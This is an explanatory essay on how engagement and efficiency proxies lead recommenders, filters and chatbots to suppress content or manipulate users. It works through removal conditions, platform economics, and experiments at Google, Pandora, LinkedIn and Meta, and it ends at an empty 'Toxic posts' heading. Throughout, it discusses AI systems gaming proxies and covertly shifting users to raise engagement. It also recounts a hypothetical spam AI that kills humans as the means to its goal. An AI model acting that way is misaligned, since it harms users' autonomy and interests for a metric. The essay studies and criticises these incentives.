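# When efficiency and engagement objectives lead AI systems to suppress content or manipulate users

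## What efficiency and engagement objectives are, and what counts as a side effect

Spam filters, recommender systems and chatbots determine much of what people see on screens. Their designers build them for purposes that are hard to measure, such as helping people find what they value, but train or tune them to raise a number that is easy to measure. The purpose is the *stated goal* and the number is the *proxy*. A system that is good at raising its proxy may do so in ways its designers never asked for. It may remove messages, posts or videos when doing so improves the number. It may also change its users so that they click more, stay longer or give better ratings. Whether either happens depends on the details of the proxy and on what the system can do. People use several terms loosely in this debate, especially "side effect" and "manipulation", so these need definitions first.

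### Stated goals and proxies

YouTube has published a fairly candid history of the proxies behind its recommender, the system that fills the homepage and the "Up Next" panel. The company built it to help people find videos they want to watch and that will give them value. Server logs don't measure that value directly, so YouTube used clicks as an early proxy. By 2011 it had learned that a click could mean very little. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click through several videos of fans talking about the match, and every click would look like a success. In 2012 YouTube added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people also stay up late watching videos when they would rather have done something else, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and a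 model predicts the ratings for viewers who don't answer.

Each addition to the proxy brought it closer to the goal, but a gap remains. YouTube concedes that a viewer may report being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, which it does not want to recommend. Its help pages now list long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the algorithm's two goals, but the system still has to learn from what viewers watch, skip, like and say in surveys.

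*Engagement objectives* are proxies that reward use, such as clicks, watch time, return visits and positive ratings, when a designer makes them a system's target. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) attributes their weakness to the fact that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. A system trained on them learns what people react to, which may differ from what they would choose on reflection. Chatbots can have engagement objectives too. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models an algorithm that maximises engagement, and its framework also covers a language model that optimises for human approval.

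An *efficiency objective* is a proxy that rewards more output per unit of cost, time, energy or staff. Suppose a mail provider wants its customers to get the mail they care about promptly, and tunes its software to lower the server cost per account. That cost is a proxy for part of what the provider wants, but the software could bring it close to zero by delivering no mail.

### Final goals, instrumental steps and side effects

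*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes final goals as ends that an agent values for their own sakes, and instrumental goals as those it pursues because they help with something else. For a trained system, it is safer to speak of what the objective rewards directly and of *instrumental steps*, which are things the system does because they help it score. A *side effect* is any result of the system's behaviour that is not part of the objective. Some side effects are also instrumental steps.

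A famous example about spam shows the difference well. At a Vanity Fair summit on 8 October 2014, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, imagined an AI whose function is "just something like getting rid of e-mail spam" and which concludes that the best way to do it is to get rid of humans, as IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk* (2014). Geier (2014) explained in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* that this would work because spam comes from humans. In this story, removing spam is the final goal and exactly what the designers wanted, so the harm comes entirely from the means. Killing people is the instrumental step, and since the objective contains nothing about people, their deaths are also a side effect.

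In the mail provider's case, the software's objective is to lower the cost per account, not to remove spam. But spam takes up storage and processing time, so deleting it may lower the cost. Removing spam is then a means to the objective, and it is also a side effect because spam is not part of the objective. Suppose the software also moves its storage to a cheaper data centre, and mail reaches some distant customers a few seconds late. The delay is a side effect but not a means, because if an engineer removed it free of charge, the cost per account would not change.

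This matters when someone tries to fix the result. Fixing the delay doesn't worsen the system's score, so further training doesn't favour undoing the fix. If an engineer blocks the deletions, the score gets worse, and training will favour any other way to make the same saving.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, illustrate the point with a simple model. They divide the world into regions and define the agent's utility (a number for how good an outcome is by its objective) as the sum of one term per region. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term stays constant whatever happens there. Anything it does in such a region serves only to gain resources for use elsewhere. Indifference doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave the region alone. If a course of action there returns at least as many resources as it uses, the agent can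 add it to its plan without losing utility, and the action becomes worth taking when the best plan elsewhere needs the extra resources. Similarly, software that is indifferent to what an inbox contains has no reason to protect its contents.

### Omohundro's argument about efficiency

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) makes the best-known case for expecting almost any goal-seeking machine to use resources efficiently. It lists efficiency among several "drives", which it defines as tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

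The argument starts from a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro pointed out that such a system gains a great deal from improving its own algorithms, because the improvement permanently raises its performance. It also gains from removing inconsistencies in its preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by its own preferences. Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems will come to behave like the rational agents of economics, who maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

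Most goals require resources. An efficiency improvement takes resources to make only once and then benefits the system for the rest of its life, so the system does best to make it early. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro added the "resource balance principle", a rule for dividing resources among a system's parts. The allocation is best when one more unit of memory or energy would add the same expected utility in every part. If it would add more in one part than in another, the system could gain by moving some of that resource to the part where it adds more.

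This is a good argument that waste tends to disappear, but it does much less to define waste. Omohundro's system makes every joule and every bit of storage count "for the creation of expected utility", so a use of resources is wasteful only relative to some utility function. For a program whose only goal is to win at chess, computing time spent on poetry is waste. Whether an efficient system removes spam likewise depends on its objective. The few kilobytes a spam message takes up are a loss if the provider's target is lower cost per account, but the message counts as output if the target is more messages delivered per dollar. If the provider sells advertising and rewards clicks, spam that people click on may be among its better traffic.

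Freeing resources does not always help, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states a limited result. If the set of policies open to a system grows from Π₁ to a larger set Π₂ that contains it, the best attainable value is at least as high as before, provided that the old options keep their value and the expansion itself has no drawbacks. Real gains in resources often fail to meet these conditions. For example, a spam classifier takes computing power to run, it will delete some wanted mail, and spammers will change their messages to get past it.

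An AI system may not take an action even if it would help achieve its goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that something would make an agent's goal more likely to succeed from the claim that agents will pursue it, and asks how far they would go to get it. Money would help with many of his goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank. Thorstad is disputing the argument that AI systems will seek catastrophic amounts of power, so his doubts about degree have less force for a far more modest step like deleting spam. He also argues that language models understand instructions too well to exploit a badly worded goal. When he gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and suggested infecting everyone with tumours, it refused. But he grants that dramatic mis-specification is easy to imagine where designers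 must hard-code the reward, and gives maximising video watch time as one example.

Omohundro's efficiency drive also differs from an efficiency objective. The drive is a prediction that a system will save resources as a means to its goal. For example, a recommender rewarded only for watch time might still use less computing power per task in order to produce more watch time. With an efficiency objective, the designers have made saving resources part of the goal itself, so we can expect it without a theory of drives.

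### Reward and horizon

Omohundro imagined a machine that reasons about its own design, but recommenders and chatbots mostly get their behaviour from training. One common method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries actions, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The *horizon* is how far into the future the system counts rewards. Designers often set it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the system maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one step later.

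To see what γ does, suppose one video keeps a viewer for ten minutes tonight but annoys her enough that she stays away tomorrow, while another keeps her for six minutes tonight and six tomorrow. The system scores the first video higher when γ is 0, by 10 to 6, but scores the second higher when γ is 0.9, by 11.4 (6 + 0.9 × 6) to 10. Real systems work on this principle. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender that credits a recommendation with the discounted sum of the engagement that follows it, such as saves and long clicks, and separately models negative patterns that predict poor long-term outcomes.

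A longer horizon is therefore a sensible remedy for clickbait, but it also gives the system more to gain by changing people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) observes that a recommender cannot make anyone addicted in a single step, but a capable one that optimises over many steps could shift a user gradually.

### Four features of manipulation

An AI system can change a user without manipulating them. Carroll and colleagues reviewed the existing definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four disputed features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

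An *incentive* exists when a behaviour would raise the reward that the system receives in training. Causal diagrams make this precise by tracing the routes from an action to the reward. But an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for the behaviour. A system may never learn to exploit its incentive, and a language model may pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet, whatever its later objective. Those who care mainly about what happens to people see little reason to include the origin of the influence in the definition. It is also unclear whose incentive should count. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) allows that it may come from a different person or system, which fits a company that profits from what its recommender does.

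*Intent* separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when its behaviour can be understood as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. They add that this implies nothing about a machine's mind and does not excuse its designers. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but without this requirement, a system that tried a harmful trick once, at random, while exploring would count as a manipulator. Philosophers disagree about the requirement even for humans. Some say a manipulator must mean to manipulate, while others say it is enough to pursue an aim while being reckless about the means.

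*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, since someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar line between manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness, and honest argument that leads people to beliefs they authentically endorse. Most people know that a feed is ranked but not how the ranking works, so a strict standard of awareness would make every feed covert. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, rejects hidden influence as the test. He gives the example of a digital health assistant that tells a user to be ashamed of the meal they just ordered, which may be manipulative even if nothing about the message is hidden. *Evaluating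 Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) focuses instead on how the influence works, and defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. Carroll and colleagues point out that manipulation doesn't require lying, since one can keep somebody off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

*Harm* is most people's main worry, and it may be the hardest of the four to define. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely because people do not bother to opt out. Some would call that beneficial manipulation, while others would say it does harm simply by bypassing people's judgement. One proposal counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it, but for a recommender, "without it" could mean a random feed, a competitor's feed, or no platform at all. To avoid the question,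 some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but then a tutoring program that orders maths exercises to help students learn more would count as manipulative.

For judging an objective, it is more useful to define *manipulation* more narrowly, as influence that the system has an incentive to exert, that works covertly or around the person's judgement, and that the person would not endorse. The definition includes incentive because one can examine it before a system is deployed. It leaves out intent, though tests of intent still help explain a change after the fact. It uses endorsement instead of harm so that the person affected makes the value judgement. As one way to find out what people endorse, Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask its users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month. But a company may dislike the answers,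 and someone whom a system has already changed may approve of the change.

### The two questions

*Low-value traffic* means messages, posts, ads or notifications that most recipients do not want. *Suppression* means removing content or reducing how many people see it, whether through a written rule or a learned ranking. For any efficiency or engagement objective, we need to know whether a system pursuing it would suppress content, starting with low-value traffic, because doing so raises its score. We also need to know whether the system would manipulate its users and, if it did, whether the measurements would show a failure or the stated goal would appear to have been met.

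## How to work out whether an objective favours removing spam

A system gains by removing an item if keeping it would lower the score more than removing it would. To check this, we need rough estimates of four quantities, all in the unit the objective is measured in, such as visits, minutes or dollars.

- *e* is the item's immediate measured value: the click, the minute of watching or the cent of advertising revenue that it brings now.
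- *F* is its effect on measured value over the rest of the horizon. If the item leads people to turn off notifications or leave the service, F is negative. If it starts a long conversation, F is positive.
- *c* is the cost of carrying the item, so far as the objective counts it. This includes storage and computing time, and also the value of whatever else could have filled the same place in a feed.
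- *d* is the cost of detection plus the loss from removing wanted items by mistake.

Keeping the item changes the score by e + F − c, while removing it changes the score by −d. So removal pays only if

e + F − c < −d

The condition has no term for whether anyone wants the item, so recipients' wishes matter only if they lead people to do something that the objective measures within its horizon. To judge an objective, one therefore has to estimate the four terms separately for each kind of item, since an average over all traffic would hide the differences.

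Mistakes can make up a large part of d. Just before 4 July 2018, Facebook's hate-speech detector took down a post of the Declaration of Independence, which contains the phrase "merciless Indian savages" (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022, *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*). If a fraction p of the removed items is spam, the system removes (1 − p)/p wanted items for each piece of spam. At p = 0.9, that is one wanted item for every nine pieces of spam.

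### A junk notification

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An app sends a junk notification that brings 0.02 visits on average, because one recipient in fifty opens the app. Sending it costs almost nothing, so c = 0. Running a detector costs the equivalent of 0.001 visits per junk notification removed. The detector also removes one wanted notification, worth 0.036 visits, for every nine junk ones, so mistakes add 0.036/9 = 0.004 and d = 0.001 + 0.004 = 0.005.

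Suppose the objective counts visits over one week. Few people become annoyed enough in a week to silence the app, so F is only −0.001. Keeping the notification adds 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019 visits, so the system keeps it. Now suppose the objective counts visits over a year, with the same notification and recipients. More people silence or delete the app in that time, and the app loses many future visits from each of them. If F is −0.05 over the year, keeping the notification changes the score by 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03. That is well below −0.005, so the system removes it.

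If F lies between −0.02 and −0.025, the notification lowers the score but removing it would lower the score more, so the objective favours keeping it. A cheaper or more accurate detector narrows this range.

### A mail network scored on a ratio

Efficiency objectives are often ratios, such as output per unit of cost. As a second illustration, take a mail network that carries 100 wanted messages at a cost of 1 each and 100 spam messages at a cost of 0.5 each. (Spam might be cheaper because it is short and comes in identical batches.)

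| Traffic carried | Total cost | Messages per unit cost | Wanted messages per unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted mail and spam | 150 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Wanted mail only | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spam only | 50 | 2.00 | 0 |

If the score is messages per unit cost, removing the spam lowers it from 1.33 to 1.00, and the network would score highest by dropping the wanted mail instead. If the score is wanted messages per unit cost, removing the spam raises it from 0.67 to 1.00. Both are efficiency objectives, so whether the system deletes or protects spam depends on whether output is defined as all messages or only wanted ones.

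An item raises a ratio if its own output per unit of cost is higher than the ratio without it. Spam yields 2 messages per unit of cost, so adding it raises a ratio of 1.00. If each spam message cost 1.5 units instead, the first score would be 200/250 = 0.8 with spam, and the system would remove the spam because of its cost.

Applying the removal condition here means multiplying an item's cost by the ratio the system would have without the item, which is 1.00 in both cases, and subtracting the result from the item's output. When every message counts as output, a spam message contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and stays. When only wanted messages count, it contributes 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so a filter raises the ratio if its cost, d, is less than 0.5 per spam message. At exactly 0.5, the filter's total cost is 50 and the ratio is 100/150 = 0.67, the same as without the filter.

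### Cheaper steps than deletion

The removal condition compares deletion with doing nothing, but systems usually have other options. They can throttle (send fewer items of a kind), down-rank (show an item to fewer people or lower on the page) or charge the sender. An optimiser picks the option with the highest score, so it deletes only when no milder option would score higher.

Throttling works well when the damage grows faster than the volume. Suppose the app sends seven junk notifications a week, and the long-run loss grows with the square of the number sent. The seven together bring 0.14 visits and lose 0.35 later (the earlier F of −0.05 each), for a total of −0.21. A single notification brings 0.02 visits and loses about 0.007 later, for a total of about +0.013. Sending one a week therefore gives a higher total than deleting all seven, and it doesn't need a detector.

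Down-ranking also loses less than deletion, and a mistake does less harm because people can still find the item if they look for it. It doesn't require a written policy either, since a feed can learn to demote links, for example, without a rule against them.

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways a moderator could respond to each post on a simulated platform with 10,000 users: do nothing, warn the author, demote the post, remove it or ban the author. Demotion cut a post's contribution to the platform by 75%. Removal cut it by 100% and also made the author about 20% less active afterwards. The objective was to minimise the squared distance from three targets: low harmfulness, and the same activity and engagement as on an unmoderated platform.

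Removing every post above a fixed level of harmfulness gave a total loss of 0.645, worse than the 0.462 from doing nothing. Two moderators that took account of future effects had losses of 0.080 and 0.061, mostly using milder actions, and one of them never banned anybody under ordinary conditions. Switching off this look-ahead substantially changed the choice of actions. I would not read much into the exact figures, because the simulation assumes that the effects on users never wear off and its targets count any lost activity as a failure. But many real engagement objectives count lost activity in the same way.

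Charging senders leaves part of the sorting to them, because they have no reason to send a message that earns them less than the fee. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, model creators who choose the quality of their work and compete for a fixed pool of rewards. If entry is free and the number of creators keeps growing, each creator's expected share and the average quality of the work both shrink towards zero. An entry fee deters low-quality contributors, and the platform can add the fees to the reward pool to pay for better work. Paying for the content a platform wants can also reduce the need for detection. In the model of *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), a platform encourages valuable human-made work by paying creators whose revenue passes a threshold. This scheme is not very different from the best one that uses an AI detector,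 and it needs no heavy computation.

Meta has charged some suspected scammers more for ads instead of banning them. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the reporting from late 2025, which draws on internal company documents. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold had to pay more to win an ad auction, so Meta sold fewer scam ads but earned more from each one. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

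A company that chose a 95% threshold purely by expected value would have to treat a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as leaving a scammer in place (0.95/0.05). Meta also appears to have budgeted for d directly. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million in half a year, including revenue lost when harmless ads were blocked by mistake. The riskiest scam ads alone brought in $3.5 billion every six months. Stone said that the 0.15% was not a hard limit and that the documents gave a selective view. Rhode Island has since sued, alleging that Meta held back because the ads make money (Engadget, *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*). Meta replied that it has removed more than 159 million scam ads. Managers made these decisions, but the same calculation would apply to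 a learned system with revenue as its objective.

### How the same calculation removes wanted content

The condition doesn't include whether people want an item, so an objective can also favour removing things they value. In another example with illustrative numbers, a feed doesn't know which users read Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany. It shows a Sorbian post to local users at random and gets 0.01 clicks per showing, while a popular German post in its place would get 0.05. With e = 0.01, c = 0.05, F = 0 and d = 0.005, the result is −0.04, so the feed drops the post. If the feed could recognise Sorbian readers and show the post only to them, e might be 0.2 and the feed would keep the post.

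Better targeting doesn't reduce fixed costs. Suppose that moderating and translating Sorbian costs $1,000 a month and Sorbian posts earn $600. Whether the platform drops the language then depends on F. If Sorbian readers would leave altogether, the platform would also lose what it earns when they read German posts, which may be more than the $400 a month it would save. But if they are bilingual and would stay anyway, F is close to zero and dropping Sorbian increases profit. A rarely used language can also be easier to detect and remove than spam, because spammers work hard to disguise their posts and Sorbian writers don't disguise their language.

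Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by several attributes that people care about, and assume that limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy includes only some of these attributes. If optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher.

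One of the paper's examples is a recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. An equal split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only the first two attributes and the others cannot fall below zero, maximising it gives about 7.07 for each of the first two and zero for diversity and well-being. This raises the proxy from 10 to 14.1 but lowers the total from 20 to 14.1. The theorem requires a real trade-off, so it doesn't apply where carrying minority-language posts uses no resources and displaces no other posts.

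### When advertising and subscriptions lead platforms to moderate

Economists have made similar calculations for whole platforms. In the model of Liu and colleagues, users are spread evenly from 0 to 1 by how extreme their posts are. A user at x gains αx from posting, so extreme users enjoy it most. Everyone gets a benefit v from reading, but loses some of it for each post more extreme than their own. The platform can delete all posts above a threshold of extremeness, and the users who wrote them then leave. An ad-funded platform earns a fixed amount per user, so it deletes extreme posts only if it gains more moderate users than it loses extreme ones.

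They show that this happens when α is less than √(2v), which is then also the best threshold. With v = 0.25 and α = 0.2, for example, the platform deletes the posts of the most extreme 29% of users, and the share of people who join rises from 47% to 71%. A subscription platform with the same values sets a stricter threshold, √(2v/3), and deletes the posts of the most extreme 59%. But subscription platforms moderate under a narrower range of conditions, because the fee already keeps many moderate users away and those who remain mind extreme posts less. In a rough check on 103 real platforms, the only two that did no moderation both relied mainly on subscriptions.

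Detection errors change a platform's incentive to moderate. When Liu and colleagues modelled a detector that misses some extreme posts and deletes some moderate ones, platforms moderated only if it was accurate enough. Subscription platforms always gained from better detection, but ad-funded platforms sometimes did not, even if the improvement was free. This happened when having a post deleted bothered users only a little, because a less accurate detector then let the platform keep some extreme users as well as the moderate ones, and the extra users brought in revenue.

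Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, view advertising less favourably. In their model, harmful content can make people spend more time on a platform, so an ad-funded platform may profit from showing it. Unless there are network effects (people joining because others have), a subscription platform has no such incentive, because harmful content lowers what users will pay. The two models' results differ mainly because Liu and colleagues' ad-funded platform earns money per user, and extreme posts drive users away. If it earned money per minute and the posts held people's attention, e would be larger and removal less attractive. So knowing that a platform sells advertising isn't enough to predict whether it will moderate.

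Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms*, combine the two effects. In their model, some users are "rational" and avoid a platform whose harmful content would leave them worse off, while "naive" users ignore the harm when deciding whether to join. A monopolist can show as much harmful content as possible and keep only the naive users, or limit it just enough to leave rational users barely better off with the platform than without it, so that they join too. If each user spent 60 minutes a day on a fully harmful feed and 45 on the limited one, and every minute earned the same revenue, the monopolist would limit harmful content only if more than a quarter of users were rational.

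Advertisers can also affect whether removing content is profitable. Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, model a monopolist that sells ads beside content which is legal but "unsafe" for brands. Let λ be the damage to an advertiser's reputation from unsafe content, φ the benefit users get from that content (negative if they dislike it), and r an advertiser's revenue per impression. In the version they solve fully, the platform does no moderation if λ ≤ rφ, because the audience that unsafe content attracts is worth at least as much to advertisers as the damage to their reputations. If λ is higher, the platform removes some unsafe content, and it removes all of it if λ is high enough relative to the cost of moderation.

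When users hardly care about unsafe content but advertisers care a great deal, a platform removes more of it than would be best for users, advertisers and the platform together. When users strongly dislike unsafe content, the platform may remove too little, because a safer site attracts more advertisers and users dislike the extra ads.

### Would a capable system see all spam as waste?

If spam lowers an optimiser's score, a more capable optimiser is more likely to remove it. It can detect spam with fewer resources and fewer errors, which lowers d. It can also trace a user's departure to a notification sent months earlier, and so detect a negative F that a cruder system would miss. This gives some support to the objection that only crude systems make these mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable one would remove spam as waste because it uses resources and annoys people.

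Greater capability doesn't change what the score measures, so a mail network rewarded for messages per unit cost will keep cheap spam even if it can accurately predict that nobody wants it. Unwanted content can also have a positive e. In a field experiment described by ProMarket, hiding toxic posts reduced engagement. A better optimiser may get more engagement from such content, for instance by finding the people most likely to respond. According to the Meta documents, users who click on a scam ad tend to see more of them, because the personalisation system treats the click as a sign of interest.

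A more careful version of the objection is that people eventually leave a service that wastes their time, so an optimiser with a long enough horizon will remove whatever they don't want. This holds only if they do leave and the objective counts the loss. Banchio and colleagues cite evidence that up to 60% of social media users have self-control problems, and such people may stay on a service they would rather use less. Others stay because their friends are there or because no rival is better. For both groups, F can remain close to zero over any horizon, so even a system that predicts their behaviour perfectly will keep the spam if it brings in more than it costs to carry.

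## What experiments show when low-value content is removed

F, an item's effect on later engagement or revenue, is the hardest quantity to estimate in the removal condition. Companies and academics have measured it by removing ads, notifications or posts for randomly chosen people and comparing their behaviour with other users'. Most of the results suggest that a system optimising the recorded measure would remove items that drive people away during the period measured, and keep items that hold their attention, whether or not they value them.

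### Ads that people learn to ignore

Google engineers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) showed in *Focusing on the Long-term* that removing low-value content can be the better choice over a longer period. They studied "ads blindness" on Google's search page, where people who see poor ads become less inclined to click on any ad.

Ads blindness is hard to measure with an A/B test, which makes a change for one group of users and compares them with a group that doesn't get it. Ads blindness develops slowly, so the test has to run for months. But the number of clicks also changes as soon as Google shows more ads, and the size of this immediate effect drifts with the season and with other updates to the system. That drift can easily be larger than the change in people's habits.

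*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* explains how the same researchers isolated what people learned from earlier ads. They kept the same browsers in each group for about three months and then showed both groups identical ads, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from earlier learning. To follow the learning as it happened, they also gave the new version to a fresh random sample of browsers each day and compared this sample with the browsers that had received the new version all along. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, which rose or fell with the quality of the ads they had already seen. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) measured that quality by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to.

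Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. On phones, where the learning effects were strong, it cut the amount of advertising it showed by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both the business and users.

Halving the ads can pay if people then click more often on the ones that remain. If the removed half brought in only 20% of the clicks, a 25% rise in the click rate on the remaining ads would recover Google's loss (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). A one-week test would show most of the loss and little of the recovery, so a system optimising weekly revenue would put the ads back.

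Google still showed many ads, and Search Engine Land's *The Early Impact Of Google Adding More Ads To Mobile SERPs* reports that the company later added a third text ad to some phone searches. The experiments showed only that the most profitable number of ads was lower over the long term than over the short term.

The music service Pandora has measured how much the length of a test matters. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups for 21 months. The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024), which summarises an earlier paper on this experiment, reports that listening time fell linearly as the number of ads rose, and that some listeners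 switched to paid subscriptions. Listeners were three times as sensitive to ads over the whole period as a month-long test would have suggested. An error that large can reverse a decision, as the longer horizon did for the junk notification.

### Fewer notifications

Facebook ran a similar test on notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), an outside blog post, quotes an account by five of Meta's analysts. They sent some users only the few most relevant notifications, and these users began to use Facebook less. The analysts suspected that greater satisfaction would eventually increase use, so they kept the experiment running for a year. Use gradually recovered and ended higher than it would have been with the usual notifications. They attribute this to people opening the app more often on their own when it interrupted them less.

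The post reproduces a chart of the recovery but gives no sample size or percentages, so the pattern is more useful than the size of the effect. A system that optimised use over the first few weeks would have gone back to sending everything, whereas one that optimised it over a year would have kept the cut.

People designed the cuts in these cases, but LinkedIn has a learned system that decides which notifications to hold back. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes training it on notifications that can wait, such as a colleague's work anniversary. Every few hours, the system takes the top notification in a user's queue and either sends it or puts it back. It receives a reward if the user visits LinkedIn before the next decision, and it maximises the discounted sum of these rewards. The reward contains no penalty for annoying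 people or sending too much.

LinkedIn's previous system predicted how much a notification would raise the chance of a visit in the short term, and sent it if the increase was above a threshold. With a threshold of zero, it would have sent every notification with a positive short-term effect, which the engineers thought would almost surely annoy people and reduce visits in the long run. They had to find a better threshold by trial and error in live tests, which typically took one to three weeks. The new system learned when not to send a notification by training on one week of data, in which the old system had made some decisions at random.

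In a one-week A/B test, users of the new system received 3.49% fewer notifications but had 0.30% more sessions. They also clicked on notifications at a 4.53% higher rate and made 4.37% fewer requests to stop receiving a type of notification. LinkedIn then deployed the system fully.

This is a clear example of suppression as a means to another goal, because the objective counts only visits and the system sent fewer notifications to increase them. The suppression is mild, though, because the system can only delay a notification, and a separate rule decides whether to send or drop it when it expires. Some of the gain also came from better timing, and a one-week test is too short to show whether the gain lasts.

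Meta found a different source of waste in Instagram's daily digest, a notification that lists new stories from people the user follows. An earlier model sent the digest to the users most likely to click on it, but many were very active users who would have seen the stories anyway. Meta's engineers dropped half of the digests at random and used the results to train a model that predicts how much a digest raises the chance that its recipient will be active. Sending only the digests with a large predicted effect substantially reduced the number sent and saved computing resources, without reducing engagement.

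The immediate value *e* of a notification is therefore the number of visits it adds, which may be much smaller than the number of clicks it gets. A system scored on clicks per notification would have kept sending digests to people who didn't need them, but those digests are waste if the system is scored on visits relative to the computing it uses. In 2025, Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* reported another reduction in notifications, from making them less repetitive, along with higher engagement rates. This is weaker evidence because engagement per notification can rise while total engagement falls.

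Notifications remain common despite these results. The Donut's *Social media is trying harder to get your attention* (2024), a newsletter item based on data reported by the Wall Street Journal, says that nearly every major social media app increased its notifications between July 2023 and January 2024. Instagram users received 12 more in January than in July, and Facebook's numbers also rose. The item doesn't explain the increase, but product teams may have targets that cover much less than a year, or new features may create notifications faster than the ranking removes them.

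### Ads that people tolerate

*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) found that removing most ads from Facebook increased use only slightly. A large increase would have given Facebook a strong reason to show fewer ads. The researchers recruited 1,810 American users to install a browser extension on their computers, which recorded their activity for six weeks and then changed the ads for some of them. Before the change, about one in eight feed items was an ad. In one group, the extension reduced the ad load by 82%, and over the next six weeks people spent only 6% more time on Facebook and viewed 9% more content. The effect on engagement did not grow when the researchers continued for a total of nineteen weeks.

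A system scored on time spent would hide the ads because doing so increases time spent by 6%, while one scored on ad revenue would keep them. With 18% of the original ad load and 9% more content, people would see about a fifth as many ads as before (0.18 × 1.09 ≈ 0.20), so each remaining ad would have to earn about five times as much to keep revenue the same.

For another group, the extension replaced each ad with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. The number of ads stayed the same, but the ads matched people's interests less well, and time on Facebook fell by 13% in the long run. Bad ads drive people away, as Google found, but Facebook's targeting seems to have removed much of that problem without reducing the number of ads.

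Facebook may also adjust the number of ads for each user. Stable differences between users accounted for 67% of the daily variation in ad load. In the researchers' model, a platform that maximises profit shows more ads to people who are less sensitive to them. The data are consistent with this. If the model is right, the platform removes ads only for people whom they would drive away.

A far longer experiment also found a modest effect. Since 2013, Facebook has assigned a small random share of new users, 0.5% of the total by 2022, to a group that sees almost no ads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed people inside and outside this group in 2022. Those who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. The researchers also offered 53,166 people money to give up Facebook for a month, with a small chance that the offer would become real. People with ads required a median of $31.04 and people without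 ads required $31.95, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published version (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion.

Several of these authors worked at Meta, which has an interest in showing that ads do little harm. But the independent browser experiment also found that hiding ads did not change how much people wanted to be paid to give up Facebook. Even measured over nine years, revenue alone would not justify removing nearly all the ads. Long exposure may have mattered so much more at Pandora because its ads interrupt the music, while a Facebook user can scroll past an ad in a second.

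### Toxic posts

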